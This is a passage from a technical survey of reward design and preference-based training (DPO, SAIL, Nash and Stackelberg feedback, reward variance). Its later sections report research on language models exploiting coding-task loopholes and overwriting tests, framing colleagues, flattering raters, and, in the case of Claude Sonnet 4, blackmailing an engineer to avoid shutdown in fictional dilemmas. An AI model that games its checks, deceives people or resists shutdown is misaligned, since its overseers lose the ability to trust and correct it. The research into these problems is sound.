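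In their method, the designer picks the best reward from a small set, selected so that her answer should reveal the most about her goal. The questions can cover flights she would never pick as her favourite. For example, choosing between a reward that leads to a 6-dollar overnight flight and one that leads to an 8-dollar daytime flight reveals the missing preference. In tests with simulated designers, small sets chosen at random led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, and carefully chosen sets did better than random ones. But none of these questions can reveal the weight of a feature that never appears in training, such as lava.

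Other extensions use several rewards as evidence. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) combines two rewards that may conflict, such as one written by hand and one learned from behaviour. It proves that optimising any reward that is plausible under its method gives a true return at least as high as optimising the worse of the two original rewards. This guarantee doesn't help if both rewards leave out lava.

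*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) deals with missing features more directly. The designer writes a reward for each of a series of environments, and the method updates its estimate of the intended reward after each one. If a new environment contains something the existing features can't describe, the designer can add a feature. The method then reinterprets all the earlier rewards with that feature included. A designer who sees a map with lava during this process can add the penalty before the robot has to cross such a map.

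## The view that preferences can fix the policy without a separate reward

The methods in the previous section use feedback to infer a reward, which a learner must then optimise. A fourth group of researchers skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Most of this work concerns language models, where the KL penalty gives a simple formula for the best policy.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

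The example of shaping a language model's reward used this formula without deriving it. Let $\beta$ be the weight of the KL penalty, so that a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. (In the models of human choice, $\beta$ had a different meaning.) For a prompt $x$ and possible replies $y$, the learner maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

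The second sum is the KL divergence between the two policies, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Now consider the policy

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

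Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy, provided the learner can represent any distribution over replies.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula to find the reward from the policy. Every policy that gives each reply a nonzero probability is the best policy for some reward, which the last equation gives. Under the Bradley–Terry model, preferences depend only on the difference between the two replies' rewards, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. The probability that people prefer one reply to another then depends only on the policy and the reference model.

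Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. Each reply gets a score, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and under the reference model:

$$h_\theta(x,y)=\beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

DPO then minimises

$$-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

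where $y_w$ is the reply that the person preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This replaces the two stages of RLHF with one, and the model doesn't have to generate any text during training.

Each update makes $y_w$ more likely relative to $y_l$, and is weighted by the probability that the policy currently assigns to $y_l$ being preferred. If that probability is 50%, the weight is 0.5; if it is 5%, the weight is 0.05. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without these weights could make the language model degenerate.

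DPO still involves a reward, but the policy encodes it as the score $h_\theta$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that a reward of this form can represent any preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model. Two rewards that predict the same preferences between all replies differ at most by an amount that depends only on the prompt, which does not change the best policy.

### The same comparisons, different policies

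A reward still does not determine the policy on its own. Dividing the formula for one reply by the formula for another gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose there are only two possible replies and the better one has a reward 1 higher, which means that 73% of people prefer it.

| Better reply under the reference model | $\beta$ | Better reply after training |
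|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 73% |
| 50% | 0.1 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.7% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 99.6% |

All four policies fit the comparisons perfectly. In the third row, the model gives the worse reply 97% of the time, yet DPO makes no further correction. This is because, as *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out, DPO compares each reply's probability with its probability under the reference model, and the better reply is now 2.7 times as likely as it was under that model. The designer's choice of reference model and $\beta$ is therefore part of the specification, although the raters never judged either.

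### SAIL

Basic DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, often between replies generated by the reference model. As training changes the policy, the policy may produce replies unlike any that people have compared. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) addresses this using the bilevel version of RLHF from the first section, with a KL penalty at the lower level.

Such problems usually require the derivative of the learner's best response. Here the formula for the best policy makes that unnecessary, because the designer can replace the reward with the policy's log-ratio. The two levels become one:

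$$\max_\theta\;J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\big[F_\theta(x,y_w,y_l)\big]$$

where $F_\theta$ is the $\log\sigma(\cdots)$ term from the DPO objective. The difference from DPO is that the replies now come from the policy being trained. This adds a term to the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta F_\theta\big]+\mathbb E\Big[\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)F_\theta\Big]$$

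The first term is the usual DPO update. The second arises because changing the policy changes which replies people compare, and it also creates an incentive to generate comparisons that are easy to predict. (The paper prints $y_w$ twice in this term, but the derivation requires one of each.)

New replies need new judgements, which Ding and colleagues tried taking either from an existing reward model or from the policy itself, using the preferences implied by its log-ratios. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and had GPT-4 compare its replies with the preferred replies in the dataset.

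| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 39.1% |
| Existing replies, some labelled by the policy | 36.4% |
| Some new replies, labelled by the policy | 50.4% |
| Some new replies, labelled by a reward model | 47.2% |

Generating new replies helped, while relabelling old ones did not. But the policy's own labels contain no new information about what people want, and the reward model's labels bring back the separate reward that DPO was supposed to remove. In tests on a smaller model, training could also become unstable when self-labelled replies made up more than 30% of the mix.

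Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, studied whether gradient steps find the best policy for SAIL's objective. For a simplified class of policies, they could guarantee that the objective has a single peak, but the guarantee holds only near the starting policy. A strong enough extra penalty for moving away from a reference policy extends the guarantee to the whole region the algorithm searches. The algorithm then finds the best policy for the penalised objective, which may not be the best for the original one.

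### Preferences that no reward represents

DPO and SAIL both assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every reply has a score. Suppose instead that three groups of people rank replies A, B and C as follows:

| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | A, B, C |
| 35% | B, C, A |
| 25% | C, A, B |

Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle: 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. No reward function can match these figures. A's reward would have to exceed B's by log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, B's would have to exceed C's by 1.10, and C's would have to exceed A's by 0.41, which would make A's reward 2.12 higher than itself.

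A reward model will still score these replies, but the scores depend on which pairs people happened to compare. If all three pairs are equally common, B gets the highest reward, even though 65% of people prefer A to B. The highest reward goes to A if nobody compares A with C, and to C if nobody compares B with C.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which predicts the probability $\mathcal P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ that a randomly chosen person prefers reply $y$ to reply $y'$ for prompt $x$. Since the model doesn't score replies separately, it can represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. With enough data and a flexible enough model, its predictions also don't depend on how often each pair of replies appears in the data.

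The designer then looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

This is a game between two policies, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy. In the example, the solution is to give A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. People prefer this mixture to each of A, B and C exactly half the time, so no rival can do better than a tie. Cai and colleagues call this standard non-domination, in contrast to maximising an unobserved utility.

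Munos and colleagues add KL penalties for both policies, which guarantee a unique equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of itself and the reference model. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with another language model as judge. The best version of Nash-MD won 60% of its comparisons with an RLHF baseline, while a policy trained only to beat the fixed reference model won 15%. Munos and colleagues caution that these results don't show that their approach is better than RLHF, because the outcome also depends on the quality of the preference model and the reward model.

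### A leader and a follower

The Nash policy may have to choose at random, which can be undesirable when users expect consistent answers. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, have the two policies take turns instead. The leader writes a reply, and the follower reads it and writes one that people should prefer. Both are language model policies here, unlike in the bilevel problem, where the designer leads. Without the KL penalties, the objective is

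$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\omega}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb E_{y'\sim\omega(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[\mathcal P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the leader and $\omega$ is the follower. In the example, the follower answers A with C, C with B, and B with A. The leader wins 40% of comparisons if it chooses A, 35% with B and 25% with C, so it always chooses A.

If a user rejects A, the follower offers C and then B, so everyone sees their favourite within three attempts. Pásztor and colleagues compare the two approaches when the three groups are the same size. With the Nash policy, a user has a 56% chance of seeing their favourite in two draws and a 70% chance in three. With the leader and follower, the chance is 67% within two attempts and 100% within three.

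The first experiment trained a model with half a billion parameters on preferences estimated from 11,826 human-annotated dialogues. The leader and a model trained with Nash-MD each won about half of their comparisons. The follower's revisions beat the original model's replies 80% of the time, the RLHF model's 66%, the Nash-MD model's 59%, and the leader's 60.5%. The follower could also improve replies by models it had not trained with, while the RLHF model made its own replies worse when asked to improve them.

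The follower had an advantage in these comparisons because it could read a draft first. The judge was also the preference model that had guided training, so the scores may partly reflect that model's mistakes. A larger experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and used outside benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 estimates how often people would prefer a model's replies to a baseline's, and IFEval checks whether replies follow explicit instructions.

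| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 67.5% |
| DPO | 33.4% | 75.2% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 61.9% |

The follower's replies were the most popular but followed instructions less reliably than the starting model's.

### Is there less to exploit?

Supporters of these methods argue that removing the reward model also removes a target for reward hacking, because the policy can't learn to produce nonsense that the model overrates. Munos and colleagues mention this as a potential advantage of optimising preferences directly.

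But a preference model also makes mistakes, especially on replies unlike those it learned from. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, search for these mistakes. They train one policy to find replies on which several preference models disagree, and another to write replies on which the models are unlikely to disagree. In small experiments with a simulated rater, the trained policies found more comparisons where the models disagreed strongly and their average prediction was wrong. Developers could have people label such comparisons, but a policy trained against a preference model could exploit the same errors.

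DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but its comparisons may leave out important replies. Suppose the reference model gives a good reply 40% of the time, a bad one 40%, and a third reply 20%. People compare only the first two, and 73% prefer the good one. With $\beta=1$, a policy that gives the three replies 58.5%, 21.5% and 20% of the time fits these comparisons perfectly, but so does one that gives them 7.3%, 2.7% and 90% of the time, because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities. A separate reward model can't learn the third reply's value from these comparisons either. But standard RLHF applies the KL penalty to everything the policy generates, so the policy would move towards the third reply only if the reward model overrated it.

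### Direct or reward-based training?

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over replies, but real models have far fewer parameters than possible replies. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show that DPO can go wrong for this reason even with unlimited, accurate data. In their example, three replies have rewards of 2, 3 and 1 and start out equally likely. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the replies probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so making the first reply more likely makes the second less likely.

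If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third replies, DPO raises $\theta$ to match the preference for the first. With $\beta=1$, $\theta$ rises to about 1, which lowers the probability of the best reply from 33% to 9% and the average reward from 2 to 1.85. A separate reward model without the policy's restriction would learn all three rewards, and training on it would lower $\theta$. Gopalan and colleagues propose a version of DPO with extra variables that compensate for the policy's limited flexibility.

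Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, ask more generally when each method is better. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and measure the true reward minus the KL penalty. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the answer depends on what each model can represent:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
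|---|---|---|
| **Policy model can represent the best policy** | DPO and RLHF do equally well | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy model cannot** | RLHF does at least as well | Either can do better |

Collecting new comparisons during training doesn't necessarily make DPO perform well when the policy model is inadequate but the reward model is not. If both models are inadequate in exactly the same way, however, DPO with new comparisons can outperform RLHF.

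With limited data, a separate reward model has another advantage. It only has to score finished replies, while a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and must account for the value of everything that might follow to choose the first token well. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect part of the reward. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$, compared with $d/n$ for DPO. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the first expression is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. However, the search for relevant features needed to reach that rate may be impractical, and the guarantee for an efficient method is weaker.

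In experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), RLHF did better than DPO when it had a perfect reward model and half of the policy's layers were frozen. DPO did better when the reward model was restricted and the whole policy was trained. With fewer comparisons to learn from, a separate reward model learned people's preferences better than DPO did.

Unreliable labels are another problem. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO tends to be more stable to train than standard reinforcement learning, but is prone to favouring long replies and overfitting noisy data. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) extends DPO to rankings of several replies. Its method guards against bad labels by also training, with a small weight, on the reverse of the model's current ranking.

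### Whose preferences?

A preference model predicts what a randomly chosen person would prefer, so its predictions depend on who is in the population. If the first group in the three-reply example grew to 55% of the population, most people would prefer A to either alternative. The cycle would disappear, and without a KL penalty, the Nash policy would always give A.

Even with the original groups, the Nash policy doesn't represent people in proportion to their numbers. B is the favourite of 35% of people, but the policy gives it only 20% of the time. It gives C, the favourite of 25% of people, 30% of the time. The mixture depends on the margins between replies, and B's large lead over C doesn't help it against A. The policy meets its own standard because no rival can beat it, but a designer who wanted to serve groups in proportion to their size would need a different objective. Cai and colleagues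 review methods that explicitly balance the interests of different groups, and note that people may misreport their preferences to influence the result.

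## The view that the training process decides the policy

The formula behind DPO gives the best policy for a reward and a KL penalty, but it leaves out how a learner reaches that policy from its starting point. A fifth group of researchers thinks that much of the final behaviour comes from the training process. On their view, a reward strengthens or weakens whatever the learner does during training, so the policy that would earn the most reward may be a poor guide to the policy that training produces.

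### Reinforcing what the learner tries

Policy gradient methods, the usual choice for RLHF, adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its expected return:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[G(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

Here $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the direction that makes trajectory $\tau$ more likely. The algorithm estimates the average by running the current policy and weighting each trajectory by its return, so the reward enters only as a multiplier on trajectories the learner has sampled.

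The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable score $\theta_y$ for each option $y$ and probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. The gradient for one score is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward under the current policy. The gradient is tiny if the learner hardly ever tries the option, and also if the option earns about as much as the learner's usual behaviour.

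Suppose the parcel robot chooses its route this way, with a lobby penalty of 2, which makes the passage optimal. With exact gradients, a robot that starts out taking the passage 0.1% of the time needs about 76 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 10%. Real training relies on samples, and in 1,000 trips the robot that starts at 0.1% has a 37% chance of never taking the passage, in which case nothing reinforces that choice.

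### What the reward leaves open

The gradient formula does not require a trained policy to seek reward, though people often describe reinforcement learning agents as wanting it. Suppose a receptionist rewards the robot by pressing a button after each delivery. Deliveries and button presses always occur together in training, so a robot that heads for the desk receives as much reward as one that seeks button presses. Training can produce either robot, depending on what the robot was doing when it was rewarded. A robot that reaches the desk by chance gets better at reaching it. It has never pressed the button itself, so training has never strengthened that behaviour.

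Training selects for high reward, but it need not favour a learner that pursues reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, including arriving at the desk.

This argument is weaker for language models, which are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. A model may already be reasoning about what a grader will reward when its output is rewarded, and training can strengthen that habit. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question.

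The same reasoning applies to penalties. A designer can penalize only the lies that someone detects, so a penalty meant to teach honesty also penalizes getting caught. The learner might learn to be honest or only to avoid detection. Training for longer may not fix this, because it fits the policy more closely to the reward, including the places where the reward is wrong. Stopping early avoids some of that, but the policy then depends more on what the learner happened to pick up first.

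### Which parts should the reward train?

Byrnes (2021) argues in *Reward Is Not Enough* that a single reward should not train every part of a learner. The essay responds to "Reward Is Enough", a paper co-written by Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis.

One of its examples is a young songbird, which has to learn to sing well while dividing its time between practising and foraging. According to Byrnes, the bird's brain evolved to use two reward signals. The part that controls the song gets more reward for better singing, while the part that decides how to spend time gets more reward for practising when the singing is worse. If both parts were rewarded for good singing, practice would be least attractive to the birds that sing badly and need it most. If both were rewarded for improvement, a bird that improved slowly would find practice unrewarding and give up.

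A bird that could plan its whole life might need only one reward, for singing well as an adult, since it could work out that practice leads to that reward. The extra signal makes up for a limitation of the learner, much like the novelty bonus in the optimal reward problem.

Another example shows that training everything on one signal can damage perception. A camper called Ned hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Suppose his brain now adjusts all its connections to make this bad experience less likely. Ned may become less keen on camping, which is the intended lesson, but he may also learn to keep his eyes shut when he hears scuttling, or stop recognising spiders. All of these changes reduce the bad signal, so his perception should learn from a different signal, such as how well it predicts what he will see next.

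Byrnes has the same worry about an AI trying to invent a better solar panel. If one reward trains both its planning and its choice of words, it may learn to say whatever gets the panel built, including things that mislead the people in charge. A separate reward for clear and honest communication might prevent this, but Byrnes does not have a specific design for one and warns that the parts of such a system could start working against each other.

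In the bilevel problem, therefore, even a perfect choice of $r$ does not complete the design, because the designer also has to choose what $r$ can change.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward can rank everything correctly and still be a poor teacher. Suppose a language model gives one of three replies, and the designer can choose between two reward models:

| Reply | Initial share | True value | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
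|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Poor | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dreadful | 1% | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly, while model 2 ranks the dreadful reply above the poor one. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy under both is to give the good reply every time. But the gradient for the good reply's score starts at 0.0099 under model 1 and 0.247 under model 2, about 25 times as large. Model 1's gradient is smaller because nearly all of its reward range separates the dreadful reply, which the language model hardly ever gives, from the other two.

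Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two replies sampled from the policy:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

It is about 0.01 for model 1 and 0.25 for model 2. Their main theorem concerns the time $t$ that training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount:

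$$t\;\ge\;\frac{C}{\big(\text{average reward variance under the initial policy}\big)^{1/3}}$$

The average is over the training prompts, and $C$ depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the length of the replies and the network. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the one used in training, and accuracy does not appear in it.

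The proof starts from the fact that a low variance makes the gradient small. A small initial gradient could still grow quickly, so Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives are small, which rules out a slow start followed by a rapid recovery. They assume exact gradients and very small steps. They also note that $C$ depends on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters, and that this sensitivity could in theory grow enough during training to offset the low variance.

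Their other theorems are about policies with a separate score for each reply. For any initial policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, while training with some almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate model gives a high reward to one very good reply and misranks nearly every pair of the others. Its training time is at most proportional to $1/\pi_0$, where $\pi_0$ is the initial probability of that reply, so the bound guarantees fast training only if the initial policy already gives that reply occasionally.

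The best reward model also depends on the policy that training starts from. Suppose there are two excellent replies, and two reward models that each reward only one of them. A policy that often gives the first reply and almost never the second will improve quickly with the reward model that rewards the first, and hardly at all with the other. The reverse is true for a policy that often gives the second reply and almost never the first. This can happen even if both policies start with the same average true reward.

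To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter language model Pythia, using an existing reward model in place of human judgement as the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own replies and replies from a standard dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true rewards without changing their order. The table gives the correlation between several properties of these reward models and the rise in true reward after one pass through the training prompts.

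| Property of the reward model | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy on Pythia's own replies | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy on the dataset's replies | −0.51 | −0.54 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Six reward models is a small sample, and one was built to be accurate but uninformative. Its variance was 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five, which helps explain why accuracy looks harmful here. Razin and colleagues say the relationship can differ with other reward models.

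More surprisingly, training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26, raised the true reward less over the first couple of passes than training on one of the imperfect reward models did. The imperfect model's advantage didn't last, because true reward levels off sooner with an imperfect reward model and can eventually fall as the policy exploits the model's mistakes.

High reward variance doesn't guarantee a good policy either. In a second experiment with four public reward models and several language models, the same reward model had the highest variance for every language model. Training with it produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise to match. Which of the four reward models worked best depended on the language model.

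Multiplying all the rewards by ten would raise their variance a hundredfold, but it would also amplify the noise in gradients estimated from samples. In preliminary tests, rescaling didn't change the pattern. How to train a reward model that separates likely replies better is still an open question.

### Behaviour outside training

Even training that succeeds on its own tasks may not determine how a model behaves elsewhere. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that language models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with four open models, two Olmo and two GPT-OSS, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

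The coding tasks had three loopholes that let a model earn the reward without solving the problem. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat anyway at most strengths of the KL penalty. In another version, the prompt didn't mention the loopholes, but the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents that described them. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the researchers combined the documents with the original prompt, all four cheated. The loopholes earned the same reward in every version, so the GPT-OSS models probably rarely or never tried them unless the prompt mentioned them.

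The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the version with documents alone, two runs of the smaller Olmo model that differed only in random seed both learned to cheat, but in a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, one did so 65% of the time and the other 39%. Cheating may not account for all of this misbehaviour, since the same model drifted slightly towards it even when the researchers closed the loopholes. The larger Olmo model showed a clearer increase compared with training without loopholes.

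The wording of the training prompt can affect how far unwanted behaviour carries over to later use. Inoculation prompting adds a request for the behaviour to the prompt during training and removes it afterwards. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that this reduces the behaviour in later use, and sketched a simple explanation. Suppose a language model cheats on 5% of tasks with an ordinary prompt and on 60% when the prompt requests cheating, and training raises the rate to 95% under whichever prompt it uses. Training with the ordinary prompt adds 90 percentage points. Training with the request adds only 35, so even if the whole change carries over, the model will cheat on 40% of tasks once the request is removed. In their experiments, prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training left less of it afterwards, which fits this explanation.

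The policy gradient leads to the same conclusion in the extreme case. If the prompt already makes every sampled reply cheat, and all the replies earn the same reward, the reward variance is zero and training reinforces none of them.

Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the prompt works only if its meaning fits the behaviour. They suggest the model may learn to show the behaviour only when something in the context triggers it. But they used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies and receives no reward. The evidence for reinforcement learning is weaker. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites one study in which the technique gave only partial protection against reward hacking, and another in which sentences that resembled the training prompt triggered misbehaviour even when they meant the opposite. *Mitigating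 Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares inoculation prompting with penalties for detected cheating on two tasks, one where a small model can overwrite the tests for its code and one that partly rewards flattery. The best interventions matched the performance of training without the loophole.

Good behaviour learned in training can be just as narrow. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes chose an unethical option in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant did nothing wrong.

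| Training data | Misbehaviour on the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with acceptable actions | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with replies that also explain the ethics | 3% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas lowered the test score without lowering misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The advice data looked much less like the test, but the model trained on it also did better on an older version of those audits. Only 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of similar dilemmas with careful replies. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice, since the rate went back up to 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

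Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They also added descriptions of software tools to reinforcement learning tasks that had been plain conversations. The user's requests stayed the same, and the tools were no help with them, but training with the tools substantially reduced misbehaviour in tests where the model could act through tools. This effect would have been hard to predict from the optimal policy for the original tasks.

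### Would stronger optimisation close the gap?

A defender of the standard picture can attribute these failures to weak training. In a small environment where the learner keeps trying every action in every state, several standard algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments showing when this is true.

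This reply has some merit. The models in the coding experiments found the loopholes despite being instructed not to in the prompt, which a designer who assumed an optimal learner would have predicted. More training also gives the policy more time to learn from a reward that is accurate but slow.

But training can need a very large number of samples to reach the optimum. Suppose a language model gives an excellent reply once in a million tries. That reply earns a reward 1 higher than any other, the other replies all earn the same reward, and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.05. The optimal policy gives the excellent reply 99.8% of the time. In 100,000 samples, there is a 90% chance that it never appears, in which case training can't make it more likely. Ten million samples would almost certainly include it, so more computing power does help in such cases, but the number of samples needed grows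 in inverse proportion to the reply's starting probability.

Better algorithms could also help with flat regions. In theory, the natural policy gradient solves the problem by rescaling each step, but Razin and colleagues point out that it requires inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as the language model has parameters.

The evidence about behaviour outside training is a bigger problem for the reply. A policy that frames colleagues and one that doesn't can earn the same reward on coding tasks, so both can be optimal, and further optimisation doesn't favour either. A designer can add the missing situations to training, but the experiments with Claude suggest that this may fix little beyond those situations unless the new data teaches something more general.

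### When the follower is not optimal

The bilevel problem in the first section assumed that the learner responds with a best policy for the reward. A designer who takes the training process seriously would replace that condition with the training steps themselves:

$$\max_{r}\;U(\pi_{\theta_T})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k+\eta\,\hat g(\theta_k,r),\qquad k=0,\dots,T-1$$

Here $\hat g$ is the gradient estimated from the samples at step $k$, $\eta$ is the step size and $T$ is the number of steps. The starting point $\theta_0$, the prompts and the stopping time all affect the final policy, so they are part of the design. The optimal reward problem already scored the behaviour of a particular learner, but most of the gradient-based methods did not.

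The difference can reverse a designer's conclusions. PARL's implicit differentiation relies on the return having zero slope at the learned policy, but the slope is also close to zero on a plateau far from the optimum. In the earlier two-action example, the slope was $p(1-p)(x-\theta)$, where $p=\sigma(\theta)$ is the probability of the wanted action and $x$ is the bonus for it. The correct response of $\theta$ to a change in $x$ was 1.

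Suppose the bonus is 1 and training stops while the learner still takes the wanted action only 0.1% of the time. Then $\theta$ is about −6.9 and the slope is 0.008, which could easily be mistaken for convergence. The Hessian at that point is $6.9\,p(1-p)$, which is positive, whereas at the optimum it would be negative. The formula therefore gives a response of $-1/6.9$, or about −0.15, instead of 1. This implies that a larger bonus would make the wanted action rarer, although each further training step with a larger bonus would make it more common. Chakraborty and colleagues' assumptions exclude this case, but it can arise when a designer runs the method on a half-trained policy.

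The penalty method of Shen and colleagues has a related weakness. It trains a second policy to estimate the best return, and if that policy gets stuck on the same plateau, the estimated shortfall is close to zero and the penalty disappears.

A designer can instead differentiate through the training steps the learner takes. This gives the gradient the right sign in the example, but it requires storing the whole run or recomputing it, and the designer can't learn from the gradient how valuable untried behaviour would be. Eureka's cruder loop doesn't assume an optimal follower, because it scores whatever policy training produces. However, the score covers only the situations someone thought to test.

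## Should a reward be fitted to preferences over its own policy's behaviour?

A designer who has only comparisons usually judges a reward by how well it predicts people's choices. In RLHF, people choose between clips of a policy trained on an earlier version of the reward.

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that standard RLHF refits the reward as if the comparisons were a fixed dataset, even though they depend on the policy that the reward produces. They call the resulting objective incorrect and blame it for policies that don't do what people want.

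Christiano and colleagues collected new comparisons as the policy changed, so their reward model could learn from recent behaviour. But each time they refitted the model, they fitted it only to the existing comparisons, without accounting for which comparisons a candidate reward would go on to produce.

The objection doesn't apply to a fixed set of comparisons. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* that the policy then has no effect on how well the reward fits the data. The two levels separate, so the designer can fit the reward first and train the policy afterwards, as in ordinary RLHF. Their method reconnects the levels by also measuring how likely the policy is to reproduce human demonstrations.

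### PARL's preference objective

PARL evaluates each reward on comparisons between clips from the policy that is best for that reward:

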